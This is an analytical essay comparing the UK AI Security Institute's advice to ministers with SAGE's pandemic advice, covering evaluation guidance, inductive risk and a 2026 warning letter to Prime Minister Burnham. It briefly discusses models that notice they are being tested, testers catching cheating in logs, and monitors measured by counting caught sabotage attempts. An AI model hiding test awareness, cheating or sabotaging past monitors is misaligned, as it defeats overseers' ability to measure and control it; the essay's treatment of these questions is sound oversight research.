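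In January 2020, SAGE was in a similar position to AI testers, with poor data from one country and no record of predictions about the virus. By the summer, thousands of researchers had studied that virus and their findings had accumulated, but AI testers largely have to start again with each new model. Some of what they learn carries over, such as how much computing time to allow, but an AI safety institute may spend years with evidence about as thin as SAGE's was in its first weeks.

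### Who holds the data?

Many hospitals and laboratories collected data on Covid-19 independently, but the developer of a closed AI model holds most of the data on it, even when nobody disputes an institute's access to the model itself.

The developer can see what people ask and how often the safeguards fail. Only Anthropic could have rerun those 9,000 requests from its staff. Jones and colleagues mostly relied on the exact probabilities their models assigned to particular answers, which a developer can look up with little computation. An outsider without those probabilities would have to ask each question many times and count the harmful answers, which would take much more computation.

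The developer also has an interest in the result. That doesn't make its data false, and Anthropic published an unflattering figure about its own older model. But an outside scientist who doubts the figure can't check it against another source, the way an epidemiologist can compare one hospital's data with another's.

### A century of methods and a first guidance document

Epidemiologists disagreed fiercely about Covid-19, but they mostly used the same concepts. In 1927 William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published a model that divides a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have recovered or died. Many of the pandemic models were more elaborate versions of it. When one team thought each infected person would infect 2.4 others and another thought 4.7, both were estimating the same quantity.

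AI testers have fewer shared units of measurement than epidemiologists. For example, AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 16 minutes. With up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the model should complete about four in five cyber tasks that would take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. The score would change if AISI used a different token limit, required success rate or collection of tasks.

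The international network of AI safety institutes, now called NAAIMES, completed its first best-practice guidance in July 2026. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside organisations that run existing, automatically marked tests. It tells them to define what they are measuring before they start, try each question several times, report a margin of uncertainty, and record the settings and whether the safeguards were on. It also tells them to keep full logs and read some of them, particularly those of failed runs.

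Its most specific advice is about elicitation. Testers who adjust their prompts until the model does well on a set of questions can't treat its score on those questions as a fair result. The guidance suggests exploring with two to five questions, using 70 to 80% of the total to improve the set-up, and keeping the remaining 20 to 30% unseen for the final test. This is sound practice, but it makes the final result less precise. With 100 questions, only about 25 would count towards the result, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a tester with few questions may need to depart from them.

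If a model's output includes a statement that it may be in a test, testers should report the statement alongside the score and discuss what it means for the result. The guidance adds that a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its output.

The guidance's exclusions show how young the field is. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, build new tests, attack safeguards, measure how much a model helps a human, or assess how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out tests of AI agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. Much of what AISI tells ministers comes from these kinds of work, including its network attack tests. The guidance also doesn't settle whether it is good practice to run tests with less computing time, which is a serious gap because such tests can miss much of what a model can do.

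Simple automated tests are still a sensible place to start building agreement. The guidance builds on a draft from NIST, the American standards agency, which NIST says was open for public comment until the end of March. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises more work on agents next. It also describes French advice that testers short of time should first work out which results would change a decision. That advice would have helped SAGE in early March 2020, when its modellers didn't know which policies ministers would consider.

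### Can repetition and inspection make up for this?

Epidemiologists can't rerun March 2020 with an earlier lockdown, so the argument over how many lives it would have saved depends on simulations. AI testers can restart a model from the same point, change one thing and see what happens. AISI's finding about token budgets came from this kind of comparison, and it is stronger evidence about cause and effect than most of the pandemic literature provides.

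Testers can also read what the model did at each step. This can reveal cheating, or show that one model acted more recklessly than another with the same pass rate. With the developer's help, testers may also be able to examine a model's internal workings.

But repeating a test only reduces the error that varies from one attempt to the next. If a simulated network has no defenders, even a thousand attempts on it won't show how a model would perform against a defended one. Repetition therefore helps mainly with questions about the test itself, while ministers are asking about the world outside it. An institute with money for more testing should often spend it on a different kind of test rather than more runs of the same one.

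### Which pandemic lessons still apply?

Putting a range beside every number is less useful for AI tests than it was for Covid-19 figures. Readers still need the range, and the experiments suggest it does little harm to trust. But repeating a weak test many times can produce a very narrow range, which may reassure people more than the number alone would. A plain statement about the quality of the evidence is therefore more important for AI tests, even though such statements seem to reduce trust more than ranges do.

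A good track record is also harder to earn. An AI safety institute can make forecasts that will soon be checked, such as whether any model will pass a certain test by June. Getting those right would show skill at judging progress, but it would be much weaker evidence that the institute is right about catastrophes, where there may be no outcomes to check forecasts against. Publishing methods and results also helps less, because outside scientists who suspect a mistake may be unable to rerun the test on the same model.

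The WHO's mistake over airborne spread is an even stronger warning for AI testers. "We found no evidence" was a poor basis for reassurance about a virus that the whole world was studying, and it is a worse one when a single institute has run 50 attempts on a model that its developer may soon update. The prospect of updates also makes it more important than in a pandemic to date every judgement, and the date needs to come with the exact version of the model and the state of its safeguards.

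Saying in advance what would change a judgement may matter most. During the pandemic, people who disagreed about the danger could expect the death figures to settle part of the argument. AI testers have no such figures, so they can always explain away an awkward result. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they start work with the model. Testers can still misinterpret the results, but preregistration prevents them from quietly changing the threshold after seeing them.

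## Should an institute recommend action or only report evidence?

An AI safety institute should normally set out the options, explain what each would probably do, and leave the choice to ministers. It should recommend a particular action only when there is an emergency and good evidence that the action would work. But reporting evidence is never completely neutral, because an adviser has to decide how much evidence is enough to justify a warning.

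In a letter to Andy Burnham on 29 November 2026, AISI's directors warned that AI might outpace human control, but the passages that Burnham and the press quoted don't recommend a policy. Burnham announced his own response the next day, in more confident language than the directors had used.

### The honest broker

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. argued in *The Honest Broker* (2007) that experts who advise politicians can choose among several roles. Suppose a visitor asks where to eat. An issue advocate recommends one restaurant. A science arbiter answers factual questions, such as which ones stay open late. An honest broker provides a guide to all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor pick.

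Pielke objects to experts who claim that science alone requires a policy, because they are hiding a political preference, but he doesn't object to open advocacy. He thinks facts settle a decision only when people share a goal. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so they mostly need to know where it is heading. But more facts about pregnancy won't end a dispute over abortion, because the two sides disagree about values.

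SAGE's paper of 26 February 2020 looks like honest brokering, but SAGE's assumptions limited the options it gave ministers. As Birch describes it, SAGE compared several measures and ways of combining them, and left ministers to choose between starting strictly and starting gently, which it called "a political decision". It had assumed that each measure would happen once and last 13 to 17 weeks at most. Birch found no firm evidence that SAGE considered repeated, sustained school closures a realistic option before 16 March, when Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College modelled closing schools about two thirds of the time for at least 18 months.

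Leaving an option off the list can steer ministers as much as a recommendation can, and it's harder to notice. Nobody can model every option, so even an honest broker has to choose which ones to model. Pielke proposes giving that choice to a group with varied views, which SAGE's narrow membership made difficult. The Imperial team acted as an honest broker when it added the missing option, but it then advocated suppression by calling it "the only viable strategy at the current time".

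### How much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, a manufacturer should be much more certain that a drug contains no lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

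The probability needed to justify action depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Let *p* be the probability that a danger is real, *M* the harm from missing a real danger and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting does less harm on average than not acting when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or when *p* is greater than *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). This threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally harmful but 10% if missing the danger is nine times as harmful, so the same evidence can justify action in one case and not in the other.

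Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report its probability and let the decision-maker apply a threshold. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and pointed out that a scientist who reports 10% has accepted that the evidence supports 10%. Jeffrey's advice is still useful, because a minister can apply a threshold to a probability but not to the word "dangerous".

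However, reporting probabilities doesn't remove the value judgements that scientists make earlier in their work. Heather Douglas showed this in 2000 using studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting a borderline slide as a tumour raises the risk of unnecessary regulation but lowers the risk of missing a poison. AI testers face a similar trade-off when they decide how long to keep trying to get a model to do something dangerous.

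Douglas also argues that values may affect how much evidence a scientist demands but can't serve as evidence themselves. An institute can therefore warn about a catastrophe on weaker evidence than it would require for a minor fault, but it can't lower its estimate of the risk to avoid embarrassing a minister.

On 13 March 2020 SAGE found "no strong scientific grounds to hasten or delay" some of its planned measures. Asking for strong grounds in either direction treats a week of unnecessary isolation and a week of delay as about equally bad, which is not a neutral judgement when an epidemic is growing and delay could do far more harm. If delay was nine times as harmful, a 10% chance that the epidemic was further along than SAGE had thought would have justified acting at once. The chance was surely higher than that, because SAGE had just learned that its figures were out of date. SAGE did go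 on to support early household isolation.

### Light and heavy advice

Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, calls advice normatively light if it doesn't endorse any course of action. Such advice might take the form "if your goal is this, then that would be effective". Normatively heavy advice tells ministers what to do. Light advice still involves some value judgements, such as which options to mention, but avoids most of the judgements that would decide the policy.

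Many of the hardest questions depend on both science and values. Birch calls these mixed judgements, and one of them was whether to start with strict measures or gentle ones. Ministers had to decide how much risk and lost liberty to accept, but they also needed to know which approach would control the epidemic better. SAGE called the decision political, which left ministers with an epidemiological question they couldn't answer themselves.

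Birch's reading of the documents shows that SAGE did recommend policy, although Ferguson told MPs in March 2020 that "SAGE does not recommend policy". On 5 March SAGE wrote that "the science supports" isolating people with symptoms and their families. This is on the border between light and heavy advice, because it picks out one course without saying that anyone ought to take it. By 9 March a SAGE paper said that "implementing a subset of measures would be ideal". On 18 March SAGE advised that the evidence supported closing schools nationwide as soon as practicable, and schools closed two days later.

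Birch prefers light advice in normal times because voters can't remove scientists. If advisers recommend closing schools and ministers agree, the advisers have decided that overwhelmed hospitals are worse than months of lost teaching. Birch calls this an accountability gap, because ministers can just say they followed the science, and nobody accountable to voters has to defend that judgement.

He thinks advisers may accept such a gap in a grave emergency if three conditions hold:

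- They have good reason to believe that one action is the best available way to avert a terrible outcome.
- A neutral list of options wouldn't reliably lead ministers to choose that action.
- The outcome would be bad enough to override the advisers' other duties, including their duty to keep decisions accountable.

Birch thinks the advice to close schools met all three. Imperial's model projected that, even with milder measures, demand for critical care would be at least eight times capacity in a reasonable worst case. In an earlier draft of the paper, Birch adds that it's hard to imagine a leader closing schools without a scientific adviser's recommendation. If advisers recommend nothing, waiting for more information looks attractive.

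The draft also describes a compromise in which advisers endorse a goal and offer several ways to reach it. Birch found this awkward too, because SAGE's "subset of measures" left ministers to choose between combinations whose effects only epidemiologists could compare.

Some philosophers object that Imperial's assumptions were too tentative to justify such a drastic recommendation. Birch replies that other models, along with the news from Lombardy and Wuhan, also supported the expectation that hospitals would be overwhelmed.

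SAGE's advice of 5 March is a harder case for Birch. SAGE believed its gentler strategy would avert a disastrous second wave in the autumn, and Birch accepts that his other two conditions plausibly held. He answers that the belief wasn't justified, because SAGE had considered too few options. He is right, but advisers who are wrong usually think their beliefs are justified, so his rule is better for judging advice afterwards than for deciding whether to give it.

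Heavy advice would be safer if advisers first asked outsiders to look for missing options, and if they stated the value judgement behind their recommendation. For example, SAGE could have written that it recommended closing schools because it considered overwhelmed hospitals worse than months of lost teaching. Ministers could then have disagreed with that judgement without disputing the science.

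### What AISI told the prime minister

The UK government set AISI up to supply evidence rather than policy. In AISI's founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. A 2025 ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, described AISI's job as building "a scientific basis of evidence" to help policymakers.

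Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, and Nate Burnikell, its director of research, sent Burnham their four-page letter on a Sunday. The next afternoon, Burnham read two passages from it to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of House of Commons committees. In the first, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies had started using AI to help develop new models, and that there was evidence that this was speeding up progress. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement, which is known as recursive self-improvement.

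In the second passage, they gave their central judgement, introduced with "We believe, though remain highly uncertain". They thought that on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, potentially causing significant harm.

According to *The Straits Times*, the directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Self (2026), in *Burnham*, reports that the directors concluded progress could now be extremely fast. They added that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way".

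### Does the evidence support the judgement?

AISI's best-known evidence concerns cyber attacks. In *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, Woollacott (2026) reports that the warning drew on AISI's finding that AI can complete increasingly long cyber tasks, and that their length is growing at a faster rate.

This is good evidence of rapid progress at hacking tasks, but weaker evidence that AI will soon build better AI by itself, which also requires choosing research questions and noticing when an experiment has gone wrong. The Attack Surface, a newsletter, describes interviews in which researchers accepted that AI could improve AI development but disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process. Of the 21 who clearly addressed whether current trends would continue until AI could match human AI researchers, 12 expected that they would. Given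 this disagreement, De Zoete and Burnikell's "highly uncertain" is a fair description.

Their central judgement also compares how quickly capabilities are growing with how quickly oversight is improving. AISI can show that capabilities are growing quickly, but the quoted passages don't measure the improvement in oversight. Testers could measure it by telling each new generation of models to attempt 100 acts of sabotage and counting how many the monitors catch. Suppose the monitors caught 90 attempts by this year's models but only 70 by next year's. Oversight would then be falling behind, at least for that kind of monitoring.

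The directors were right not to treat the lack of evidence as reassurance, which was the mistake the WHO had made with airborne spread. They wrote that nobody had shown current safety techniques would be adequate, which leaves open whether they will be. The statement would be more useful if AISI also defined "adequate", so that companies knew what they had to demonstrate.

### Did they recommend anything?

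None of the quoted passages proposes a law, a pause or any other specific measure, so they are light advice by Birch's definition. But the phrase "on the current course" suggests that somebody should consider changing course, much as "the science supports" hinted at a recommendation in 2020.

The passage about late evidence goes further. If proof of a sharp acceleration may arrive only after it has begun, ministers who wait for proof may act too late. AISI can fairly make this argument from inductive risk, because it would be warning ministers of the harm that waiting could cause without telling them how to respond.

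Heavier advice wouldn't have met Birch's conditions. The possible harm was serious enough, but nobody had good evidence that one particular action was the best way to prevent it. Light advice was also enough to get Burnham's attention, since he responded within a day.

A vague warning can justify minor precautions but not drastic ones. Suppose that missing a real danger would be 200 times as bad as setting up a committee nobody needed. The committee is worthwhile if the chance of danger is above about 0.5% (1 ÷ 201), assuming it would help. If missing the danger would be only three times as bad as a needless halt to AI development, the chance would have to exceed 25%. The words "could" and "highly uncertain" could describe a 2% chance or a 40% chance, so a minister considering a halt would need a numerical estimate.

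### How Burnham used the letter

Burnham presented the letter to the committee as part of "a new conversation about AI". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek an international agreement, the Manchester Compact, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, he wants four guardrails: people should be able to control AI, developers should be open about the risks, independent experts should check that developers are managing them, and AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

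His language was stronger than AISI's.

| Subject | AISI's directors | Burnham and his office |
|---|---|---|
| AI building AI without people | "highly uncertain" how far this goes | The prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months" |
| Overall danger | Capabilities "could advance faster" than oversight | "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point" |
| Pace | Progress "could now move extremely quickly" | "much faster than anyone expected" |
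| Response | None in the quoted passages | "humans must always retain control over AI systems" |

"Tipping point" suggests a threshold beyond which events are hard to reverse. That may prove right, but it is a more specific claim than AISI's directors made. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Burnham's office wrote more carefully that "it looks like we could be approaching" such a moment, but the headlines used the sentence without "could".

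A Reuters story in The Straits Times also attributed one of Burnham's own remarks to AISI's letter, which made the institute seem more confident than it was. After reading out the first passage, Burnham commented that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The official transcript, the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), closes the quotation before that remark. AISI could make such errors less likely by starting any letter that ministers may read aloud with a one-sentence summary that includes its uncertainty.

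The timing made the warning seem better supported than it was. The previous Friday, a cyber attack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Those are good reasons to improve cyber defences, but criminals' use of AI is only indirect evidence of the danger that AI will escape human control. Reports can also rise because organisations have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks.

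On the other hand, Burnham was more open about his reasons than ministers had been when they claimed to be "following the science". He read out the directors' uncertainty along with their warning, and published the letter that afternoon. He also told MPs that his intervention drew on conversations with AI companies and other leaders as well as AISI. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on the letter. It is unclear from the announcement whether Downing Street had asked AISI to write. Future letters should include who asked for the advice and what they asked, because answering a minister's question puts an institute in a different position from volunteering a warning.

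AISI's role is also becoming less purely advisory. The Prime Minister's Office promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Drafting standards means choosing which risks matter and how much checking is enough. AISI knows a lot about what testers can measure, so it's a sensible choice for the technical part. But if it also evaluates whether the standards are effective, it will be judging its own work.

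The timetable is slow given the warning. G20 leaders won't meet under the British presidency until November 2027. At the rate AISI calculated in February, the length of cyber tasks AI can complete would grow nearly sixfold in the year before then. Burnham acknowledged that the world couldn't wait for the summit.

### How did people react?

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, welcomed the four principles but doubted that the companies would go along with them (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). He complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company was using AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed. That shows they are worried, but not that they will accept independent checks when the results are inconvenient.

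The letter also alarmed people abroad. In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen (2026) called it ominous and wrote that it had raised eyebrows all over the world. The headline, *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, described the letter's senders as the people who know most about AI safety in the world. Readers who trust AISI that much may take its warning as settled, even if the directors repeatedly say they are uncertain.

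The main sceptical arguments date from earlier in 2026 and concern similar warnings from the AI industry. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, some critics accused the signatories of bad faith because they included company chiefs, who could stop if they wanted to. Others suspected established companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published in September, Krasodomski (2026) took a warning from Anthropic seriously but argued that nobody should use it as cover for entrenching American AI companies or escalating the rivalry with China.

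These objections apply less to AISI, which doesn't sell AI models. But AISI relies on the companies for access, and Burnham consulted two of their leaders before he spoke. AISI may also gain from alarming ministers. The latest Budget provided another £500 million for a package that includes testing advanced AI, as well as cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. This is a reason to judge the letter by its evidence rather than by who sent it, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong or insincere.

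### Compared with pandemic advice

The letter did several things well by the standards of early 2020. Its authors signed it by name, distinguished what companies are already doing from what might follow, and stated their uncertainty in the same sentence as their main judgement. The public could read it a day after its date, whereas SAGE's first minutes took four months to appear.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* had promoted AISI's Trends Report as "putting hard numbers" into a speculative debate. Yet none of the quoted passages attaches a probability or a date to the central judgement. They also omit whether anyone at AISI disagreed and what evidence would change the directors' minds. Nobody can check yet whether the warning was accurate, and without a probability or a date it will be hard to check later.

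The biggest gap is the lack of options. Light advice can include them, as long as it doesn't pick one. *Pacing the Frontier* shows one way to do this, although its signatories were openly campaigning. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development, in case people later decided to use them. AISI could instead say that if ministers want to be able to slow development later, somebody has to build the tools first.

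MPs had already begun to set out the choices. Eleven days before AISI's letter, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British policy. They included the lack of legal powers to get access to models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous AI. Elected politicians can properly recommend such powers because voters can hold them responsible. AISI could help by estimating what each would achieve, along these lines:

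| If ministers want… | They would probably need… | AISI could estimate… |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning of self-improving AI | Companies to report how much of their research AI does | How many months' notice this would give |
| Independent checks on safety claims | Legal access to unreleased models | How many more flaws testers find with extra time |
| The ability to halt a dangerous system | A power to stop it, and cooperation from other countries | How quickly a halt could take effect, and what it couldn't reach |

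AISI has reason to avoid this kind of advice, because companies that let it test their models voluntarily may not welcome an estimate of how much more it would find with legal powers. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described it in October as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. But ministers need such an estimate to choose sensibly between voluntary and compulsory testing, and AISI is one of the few bodies that could produce it.

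AISI gave evidence to Byrne's committee in October, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs could call de Zoete and Burnikell back and ask how likely they think their warning is to come true, by when, and which of the committee's proposals would help most.
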